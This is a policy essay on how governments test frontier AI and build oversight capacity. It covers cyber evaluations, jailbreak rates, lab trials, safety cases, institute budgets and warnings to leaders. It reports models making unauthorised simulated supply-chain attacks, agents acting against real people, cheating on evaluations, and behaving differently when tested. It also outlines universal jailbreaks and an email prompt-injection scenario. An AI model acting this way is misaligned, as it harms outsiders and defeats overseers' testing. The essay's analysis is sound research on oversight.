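How many people attempt attacks depends on what they want and which models they can get. Attackers would normally face the safeguards that AISI switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in eight tries. But repeated attempts often fail for the same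 reason, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse, so an attacker's real odds could be much lower. Safeguards offer little protection, however, on models that people can download and alter. The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

An AI agent may also attack without being asked to, so some tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol might still do more harm overall if a hundred times as many people used it.

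The damage from a cyberattack depends mostly on the victim. In late 2026, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an attack that Engadget describes as AI-powered. How much people suffered depended on whether they could still get their payments, and no cyber range simulates that.

The table below is an invented example in which 200 criminals a year try to use one model to attack hospitals. The model's test score is the same in every row. An attack that gets past the safeguards succeeds 20% of the time in the first two rows and 5% in the last.

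| Situation | Attempts that get past safeguards | Successful attacks | Damage per attack | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stays on the developer's servers, with strong safeguards | 20 | 4 | $5m | $20m |
| Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards | 200 | 40 | $5m | $200m |
| Anyone can download it, but hospitals have better monitoring and backups | 200 | 10 | $2m | $20m |

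A government that looked only at the test score would miss a tenfold difference in harm. It would also miss that improving hospitals' defences can do as much good as keeping the model behind safeguards.

### A trial with people in a laboratory

Researchers can measure a model's practical effect more directly by giving it to some people and not to others. The best example in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet.

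Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed. But the most determined novices may have used the model more and also worked harder at everything else. Hong and colleagues also registered their plan in advance, which stopped them from choosing whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

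Only 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people), a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this gap could be due to chance. When the researchers combined the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

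AISI tested whether novices could write a feasible virus procedure, while the other study tested their work in the laboratory. AISI's finding that AI gave novices 4.7 times the odds of writing one looks far more alarming, but a novice with an excellent written procedure can still contaminate the cells. A government that relied only on the written test would probably have overestimated how much these models helped in the laboratory.

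Evidence this good is expensive. The trial needed 153 volunteers, laboratory space and a whole summer, and only nine people completed the workflow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 700 participants by the standard formula. By comparison, AISI can repeat a run of Zero Energy for less than the price of a day in a laboratory.

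The trial also became outdated quickly, because its participants used models from mid-2025 that developers had replaced several times by December 2026. Its result is good evidence that those models did not turn many novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models people can use now. A government could run a smaller trial every year, or use quick written tests to decide which new models justify a full trial.

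### When models outgrow the test

Quick tests have their own problem, which is that models can become too good for them. METR's time horizon shows why. METR finds it by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. In a simple version, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes half of all eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks.

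The method works only if the model fails some of the tasks. Suppose the six longest tasks in a test each take a person ten hours, and a model completes all six. A model with a time horizon of 40 hours would do this about one time in four, and a model with a horizon of 200 hours would do it about three times in four. A perfect score is therefore compatible with either horizon, although the second model can do far more.

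In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR raised this limit in November by introducing longer tasks. But to time one person on a week-long task, METR has to pay an expert for a week, and it needs to time several people per task to get a dependable average.

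AISI's narrow cyber tasks have almost the same problem. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI can still calculate a time horizon for such models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, they succeed too often for the calculation to work. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models fairly with older ones, but its trend line therefore understates what the newest models can do.

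The overall direction is still fairly certain. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period from METR's data on software tasks. Two separate sets of tasks therefore give similar rates of progress, though neither shows exactly how capable the best model is.

### Why the score is usually a minimum

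Completing a task in a test shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post.

AISI's earlier work shows how much the set-up affects test results. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach its earlier level of success. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A criminal group with more money could let it continue. A person could also help the model when it got stuck, and AISI did not measure how far the Astra models could get with that help.

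Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in the scoring software, for example, gets credit for a skill it may not have. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did as well as its score. AISI also gave the models extra access on Zero Energy, which made the test easier than planned. The results show the minimum that the models can do from that starting position, but the models might have found it harder to get in from outside.

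### Why passing proves little

A model can be unsafe even if a company's tests find no failures. Suppose testers run an agent 300 times and it never attacks an outsider. If its true attack rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks. The testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. If a company runs the agent a million times a day, a rate just below 1% could mean almost 10,000 attacks a day.

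As a rule of thumb, after *n* runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To show that an agent misbehaves less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. A GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy typically costs $168, and at that price three million runs would cost about $500m.

It is even harder to prove that safeguards work, because attackers look for the one method that gets past them. AISI has found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another company's model released six months later. The second company had made real progress, but a tester who gave up after six hours would have reported that its safeguards held.

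A clean result can also go out of date. In April AISI could have reported that Mythos Preview was unable to complete Cooling Tower, but a newer version completed it within weeks. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

Evaluations are still useful to governments. A model that fails a simple task by a wide margin, even with good tools and a large budget, probably can't yet do a much harder one. But when testers find nothing dangerous, a government should ask how hard they tried before it takes comfort from the result.

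### Better tests

Testers can make their targets more realistic. AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, and intends to test models from other companies. It has also said it will add active defenders to its ranges, which would help answer the question Haigh left open of whether a model can get past a capable security team.

They can also spend their money better by using optstop, a tool AISI has released that stops repeating a task once the result is precise and continues where it is still uncertain. In July 2026 an international network of evaluators met in Seoul to work on common methods, which could help settle what words like "hardened" mean.

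Testers also have to protect outsiders from their tests. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A state institute had exposed the public to the kind of danger it exists to study. It has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

On 12 October 2026 AISI published guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It covers the technical practices that AISI thinks companies need most urgently and how AISI will work with industry to develop them. According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), the guidance addresses gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. A test shortly before release comes too late for those stages, as the Hugging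 Face break-in showed. But developers can ignore the guidance.

### Written safety cases

AISI has also promoted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. Britain began requiring them for oil platforms after the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people.

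In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. A developer using it lists the ways the model could do major harm and, for each one, finds a test task that is easier than the real attack. The developer then shows that the model fails the task even with good tools, and argues that no likely improvement would change this. This gives readers much more to question than a bare test score does, because they can challenge any of these steps, for example by pointing out that the developer gave the model too few tokens.

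After Zero Energy, this argument would be very hard to make for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI would have to argue instead that safeguards stop people from misusing the model, that its own controls stop the agents from attacking on their own, or that defenders would catch most attacks. In 2025, AISI published an example safety case based on safeguards. Such a case is harder to defend because it depends on how people and companies behave as well as on what the model can do.

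A safety case can also give false comfort, since the company that writes it wants to conclude that its system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He recommended making safety cases shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

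## Expertise, staff and money inside government

A written safety case only helps a government if it employs someone who can find weak steps in the argument. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, depends on staff, money and skills as well as legal powers.

People in government need to understand AI at three levels. Specialists have to run tests and criticise tests that other people run. Officials who advise ministers need to question the specialists who build a simulated network, but don't need to build one themselves. Legislators have to judge between policy options.

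Suppose an AI agent takes over a simulated hospital network in three of ten runs. A specialist would read the records of the seven failed runs and might find that the agent had run out of tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more would succeed more often. An official would ask how closely the simulation resembles real hospitals. Legislators would have to choose between paying for hospital backups and making developers delay releases. If the government had hired only specialists, ministers would have to accept their findings on trust or ignore them.

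### Three institutes compared

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in mid-2026 that it had £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5bn, though it shares these with other researchers. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

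The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the government turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation, pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

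The official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms the centre's new name. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and is the industry's main contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' AI and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. AISI has no comparable duty to defend its national industry, so the two budgets pay for somewhat different work.

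The centre receives $10m a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is roughly right (AISI's £66m is about $86m at $1.30 to the pound), but the $10m is a ceiling. The 2026 spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), does not mention the centre in its paragraphs on NIST and leaves the details to an explanatory statement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes that statement, which sets aside at least $55m for NIST's work on AI, with "up to" $10m for the centre.

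Much of what the American government knows about AI is not reflected in the $10m. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and could draw on experts from other agencies and test in classified settings. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* judged the government's capacity insufficient for extreme risks and proposed a larger centre with more specialists and its own high-security computing facilities.

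More money may not come soon. President Trump's budget proposal for 2027 would cut NIST, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). But Congress can ignore such proposals, and for 2026 it gave NIST far more than he had asked for.

The centre also keeps losing its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination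 with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could lead the centre to alter or soften its findings, and others thought it might bring influence and money.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, mainly enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission's technology department and began in 2024 with about €46.5m moved from existing programmes. The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding or on helping businesses adopt AI. In 2025 the office offered outside organisations contracts worth about €9m for technical help with AI safety, including tests for biological and cyber risks.

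| | AISI | American centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with recent departures | More than 125, many not working on safety |
| Budget | £66m a year before the 2026 Budget | Up to $10m for 2026 | About €46.5m at the start |
| Typical pay for specialists | About £65,000 to £145,000 a year | Generally below $200,000 a year | Roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month at entry, before allowances |
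| Computing power | Priority access to public facilities worth over £1.5bn | Shares testing with other agencies | Buys technical help from contractors |
| Legal authority over developers | None | None, as its agreements are voluntary | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines |
| Place in government | Science department, with a direct link to the Prime Minister | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | European Commission |

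None of the three has everything it needs. AISI has the strongest testing team but can't compel companies to cooperate. The AI Office has that power but has to buy much of its technical help from outside. A regulator with AISI's staff and the AI Office's powers would be much stronger than either.

### What the British Budget paid for

In November 2026 the British government announced another £500m for AI security, more than seven times AISI's annual budget, though AISI won't receive all of it. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the money is for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not give the share for each purpose or the number of years the money covers.

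AISI's gain depends on how much of the £500m goes to testing. If the money covered three years and a fifth of it went to testing, AISI could gain about £33m a year, increasing its budget by half. If testing got a twentieth, the gain would be about £8m a year. A small share for testing could still be reasonable, since better backups also protect hospitals from human criminals, but it would be a mistake to count the whole £500m as money for understanding AI.

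### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

AISI has advertised most of its technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000, including a special allowance for scarce skills. Anthropic has advertised research jobs in London at more than £250,000, not counting any shares in the company. No government can compete for the most sought-after researchers. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m, ten times the American centre's annual budget.

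AISI has hired good people anyway. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, attributes this to the appeal of the mission and more flexible hiring rules. The chance to test unreleased models from several competing companies also attracts researchers. Academics may never get that chance, and a developer's employees normally see only their own company's models.

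British departments normally have to fill jobs through open competition, which can take months. AISI piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster but kept interviews and outside oversight. The approval covers a type of job, so managers do not have to argue for an exemption for each hire. Other governments could easily copy this.

Wallich also describes rules that still make it harder to hire, keep and use experts. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff who could earn more by leaving. Security clearance can exclude experts who have not lived in Britain for long, so a researcher may be able to test a model but not discuss the classified results. Name-blind applications and standard interview panels make hiring fairer, but they can hide the unusual publications or software projects that distinguish a good evaluator. A government could keep the standard process for most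 jobs and let specialists judge the technical part of applications for technical jobs.

Fixed terms can make lower pay acceptable, since an engineer may take a pay cut for three years but not for a whole career. DARPA, the American military's research agency, hires most of its programme managers for three to five years and relies on special authority to recruit them outside ordinary civil service rules. But short terms mean a small institute has to recruit often. If it has 100 specialists who each stay two years, it has to replace about one a week, or one a fortnight if they stay four years.

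An institute can keep some of what departing staff know by building it into shared tools. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free to use, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Recruits who already know Inspect can start useful work sooner.

Governments can also borrow people through secondments, in which an expert works for the government temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies do this with universities and some nonprofits, normally for up to two years, and the home institution can keep paying the salary. This suits the hiring of AI experts well because many academics want to return to research. A secondment from an AI developer is riskier because the expert would be testing the products of a company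 they are due to return to.

Training can help officials who will never be specialists. Wallich and a colleague developed a course on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. The civil service has over 500,000 staff, but most of them don't need the course, so this is a useful start. The officials who most need it write advice for ministers, buy AI systems or run services that an attack could stop.

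### People who move to and from developers

Hiring from industry brings in people who know how developers work, including how they might hide a problem. It also creates a conflict of interest if an evaluator hopes to work for one of the companies later, which is one route to regulatory capture.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms had generally been tougher in their enforcement work. A lawyer can impress future employers by winning difficult cases, while an examiner may please them more by approving their applications.

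Finding a serious flaw makes an AI evaluator more employable, but publicly embarrassing a company might not. Evaluators could therefore be motivated either to look hard for flaws or to go easy on companies they may want to join. A government can encourage thorough testing by publishing methods and having a second team review important results. It can also ban staff from joining a company they recently tested, but a two-year ban would put off many recruits because so few companies build frontier models. Barring staff only from work on the particular models they tested would put off fewer, and a longer ban could apply to senior managers.

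AISI also relies on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, which affects recruitment as well as testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They suggest that AISI do more work besides pre-release testing, such as helping to set standards for private testing companies. That work would protect AISI if a developer withdrew access, but some of its best researchers joined to test unreleased models and might leave if they no longer could. A legal right of access would help AISI keep them.

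### Advice for legislators

Testing institutes mostly work for ministers. Legislators need advice of their own, partly because their job includes checking what ministers tell them.

The US Congress once had its own body for assessing technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. When a committee asked for a study and the board agreed, OTA's staff worked on it with a panel of outside experts and people affected by the technology. The report usually gave the arguments for and against several options and left the choice to Congress. OTA published about 750 studies.

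One of its best-known papers dealt with President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, concluded for OTA that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon wanted OTA to withdraw the paper, but outside reviewers supported it and OTA refused. Members of Congress could use this advice without understanding the physics of lasers themselves, but they needed someone outside the Pentagon who understood it.

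OTA closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses of Congress the previous November after promising to cut government, and they started with Congress's own budget. OTA cost only about $20m a year, but critics said its studies took too long and duplicated other bodies' work, and some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats. The complaint about time was fair, as a full study often took more than a year. Congress ended OTA's funding but never repealed the law that created it.

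Other bodies took over parts of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the National Academies carry out long studies under contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. GAO can question agencies and inspect their records, which is useful for checking whether a testing institute does its job. But GAO lacks a board like OTA's, in which members from both parties and both houses chose the studies. That board made it harder for either side to dismiss OTA's results.

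Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989 and partly inspired by OTA, has survived. Its best-known product is a four-page briefing that outside experts review before publication. A member can read it before a debate, but it can't match the depth of an OTA study. An 18-month study of AI models will describe models that nobody uses any more, so short briefings suit that subject better. Long studies are still useful for questions that change more slowly, such as how to compensate victims or divide powers between agencies. An AI version of OTA would need to produce both briefings and long studies, with some staff free to answer questions within days.

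Fellowships put an expert in a legislator's office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. Fellows can help draft a bill and explain a test result on the day of the vote. However, they usually leave after about a year and serve one member or committee, so Congress as a whole learns less than it would from a public report.

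Private funders pay for many of these fellowships. In 2023 Politico reported that fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Horizon denied that its funders steered the fellows. Public funding would remove the potential conflict of interest for a few million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what Congress spends on itself.

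### Learning about AI by using it

Officials can also learn about AI by using it in their own work. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that the American government is falling behind the private sector in using AI, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond to the gravest dangers. Forethought also supports steady adoption because oversight has to keep up with the technological power of the companies and groups it covers, and because a government that has hardly used AI before a crisis may rush to adopt it and make serious mistakes.

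A related argument is that officials who do not use advanced AI will not understand it. An official who has watched an AI agent complete a routine task perfectly and then invent a figure in the next will read a company's claims about reliability more carefully. Regular users also notice how quickly the models improve, which is easy to miss in a yearly report.

Everyday use of AI teaches officials little about its most serious risks. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise letters won't see what it can do without its safeguards, and good results on routine work may make them too trusting. Everyday use is therefore better suited to training officials and legislators than to training specialists, who still need proper tests of AI systems.

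Adoption also creates security risks. Forethought warns that governments might deploy unsafe AI systems, and that outsiders could exploit systems inside government and undermine the government's independence. Wallich points to what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta", in which an AI system has access to sensitive data, reads material from strangers and can take actions. A stranger could send a department an email with hidden instructions, and an agent that reads the inbox might follow them and forward confidential files. Removing any one of the three makes such an attack much harder. For instance, staff could learn to use agents on public documents before anyone connects one to tax records.

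A government that depends on a developer's products may also find it harder to punish that developer. If a welfare department handled most of its claims with one company's model, ministers would hesitate to order that model off the market. Departments can reduce this problem by using several suppliers and practising working without any of them.

Forethought also suggests forming emergency teams of AI experts whom governments could bring in during a crisis if they haven't prepared in time. These teams would work best if they already had security clearance and had met the officials they would advise, since arranging this during a crisis would delay their help.

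### Overseers who fall behind

These measures all assume that people can understand AI systems well enough to judge them. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this assumption weakens as systems become more capable than their overseers. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are secret for commercial reasons, so forcing the company to reveal them would largely solve the problem. Some frontier models, however, can detect a test and change their behaviour, in which case even full access to their parameters and training records may not be enough to judge them.

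Rost compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, including AISI and developers' voluntary commitments. He finds that the public's ability to understand and contest decisions suffers more consistently than the means of correcting a system. He acknowledges that he rated all six himself, and that he cannot tell whether oversight of the most capable AI is weak because the AI is so capable or because the institutions are new and voluntary. The second explanation would be much better news, because more staff and legal powers could fix the problem.

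*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. Rost applies this to an imagined superintelligent system that holds public authority, and finds that it would fail four of six requirements for legitimate government. Better institutions might fix two of the failures. The other two are that citizens could not follow the system's reasons and could not effectively challenge its power. This is a more extreme case than a government overseeing a private company's model, where people still make the law.

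Governments already oversee people who know more than they do. A health minister who can't perform heart surgery can still compare hospitals' death rates and dismiss a manager whose results are poor. But judging by results works badly for an AI system if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if the system behaves well only while someone is watching.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A person who could never have discovered a mathematical proof can use a simple program to confirm that each step follows. The same is true of some software, but not of a plan to reform a health service, where mistakes may take years to appear. Officials could therefore rely on systems they do not understand when the results are easy to check, and keep people in charge of work such as health reform.

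AI may be able to help people supervise stronger AI. In a 2023 experiment, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model and came close to the level of GPT-3.5, though it usually did worse than when trained on correct answers. So a weak supervisor can get good work from a stronger model. But the experiment did not involve a model that deceives its supervisor, and people could check the results because they knew the right answers.

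It is unclear whether these methods will improve as fast as the models. According to the Associated Press (2026), the British Prime Minister told a parliamentary committee in November that AISI believes, without being certain, that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. If that happens, officials can still limit what a system may connect to, require a person to approve its most dangerous actions, or forbid a company to build it. They would not need to follow the system's reasoning, but they would have to act while people still controlled the computers it ran on.

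## How findings reach the people who decide

Officials can restrain a dangerous AI system only if someone with the power to act receives a warning and acts in time. The classic study of how this can fail is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), about the Japanese attack that killed some 2,400 Americans on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year. In October they decoded a message in which Tokyo divided Pearl Harbor into five zones and requested the positions of the ships in each. On 27 November Washington sent the Navy's commander in Hawaii a "war warning".

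Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the clues that pointed elsewhere. Tokyo also asked about ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle, and most of the evidence suggested an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan launched at almost the same time. The signals look obvious now because everyone knows what followed. The historian David Kahn disagreed in 1991, arguing that the Americans had too little information, since no decoded message had mentioned a plan to attack Pearl Harbor. With frontier AI, governments probably need both better analysts to find the signals in the noise and better access to get the signals they lack.

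The warning also left commanders to work out what to do. General Walter Short, who led the Army in Hawaii, expected sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together where guards could watch them. This made them easier to bomb. The Navy wrongly thought the Army's radar was running all day, and the Army wrongly thought the Navy's planes were patrolling far out to sea.

### Why leaders ignore warnings

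The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures usually came from the leaders who received the intelligence, and seldom from the people who collected it. Alexander George and Jane Holl added in *The Warning-Response Problem* (1997) that leaders have a motive to doubt a warning, because accepting it may force them into a decision with serious drawbacks and an uncertain benefit. These studies draw mostly on failures, because a warning that works leaves no disaster to investigate. They are therefore more useful for explaining how warnings fail than for estimating how often they do.

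Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but more than a year later there was still no bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article in LabourList, blamed competing priorities. Shortly before Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, the journalist Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him.

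AI companies can reach leaders more easily than most official advisers can, and this sometimes helps safety. Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister in 2023, recalled the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him that progress had surprised even them, and AISI grew out of that meeting, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But a company can use the same access to lobby against a costly rule, and ministers who learn about a risk mainly from the industry may rely on the industry's view of how to handle it.

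False alarms make leaders less willing to listen to warnings. About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour. Admiral Husband Kimmel, the Navy's commander there, waited for confirmation because he had received so many false submarine reports.

Yet a system of warnings can be worth having even if most of them are false. Suppose a state institute warns hospitals whenever criminals seem about to attack them with a new model. Each response costs £2m and, if the warning is true, prevents £100m of damage. If one warning in 20 is true, responding to 20 warnings costs £40m and prevents an average of £100m of damage. But there is a 36% chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) that all 20 warnings will be false, and a minister might well stop responding before the twentieth.

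Responsibility for AI risks is also divided. AISI is part of the science department, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and other departments run the services that an attacker would target. In April 2026 two ministers warned business leaders that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that previously only rare experts could find (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Seven months later, after attackers had hit a government department, Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

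Parliament can have trouble getting information too. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting.

Finally, a reader may not understand how worried an adviser is. In 1951 American analysts called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Technical findings can also be hard to use if nobody explains what they imply. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This keeps scientists out of politics, but someone else has to tell ministers what a doubling time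 of eight months means for hospitals.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave a much plainer warning about the growing risks of frontier AI. The letter is dated 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham had asked for its publication, and he quoted it that day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

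The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' main claims. They said companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also said current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

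The claim about safety techniques is the best supported, because AISI had already found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The conclusion is a forecast, and readers can't tell from "could" and "highly uncertain" whether the directors thought the chance was 5% or 50%. The NCSC was more precise in November, when it judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%. AISI may have had no sound basis for such a number, but it could have said what evidence would make its directors more or less worried.

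The uncertainty became less visible as the warning spread. "Highly uncertain" became "not certain" in the Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham told the committee, "We're at the tipping point". A reader who saw only that remark would think AISI was much surer than it was.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

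Burnham could also point to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. The department detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November, took a range of services offline, and confirmed on Saturday that it had been deliberately attacked, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal. The department had no evidence that personal data had been lost, but was still investigating.

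Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* quotes Burnham telling the committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The government had not identified the attackers or said which tools they used. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that Burnham's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Ordinary attack software is also fast, so speed alone is weak evidence. Records of an attacker planning steps, reading the results and quickly changing course would be stronger evidence, because the NCSC has seen AI models do this when connected to ordinary hacking tools.

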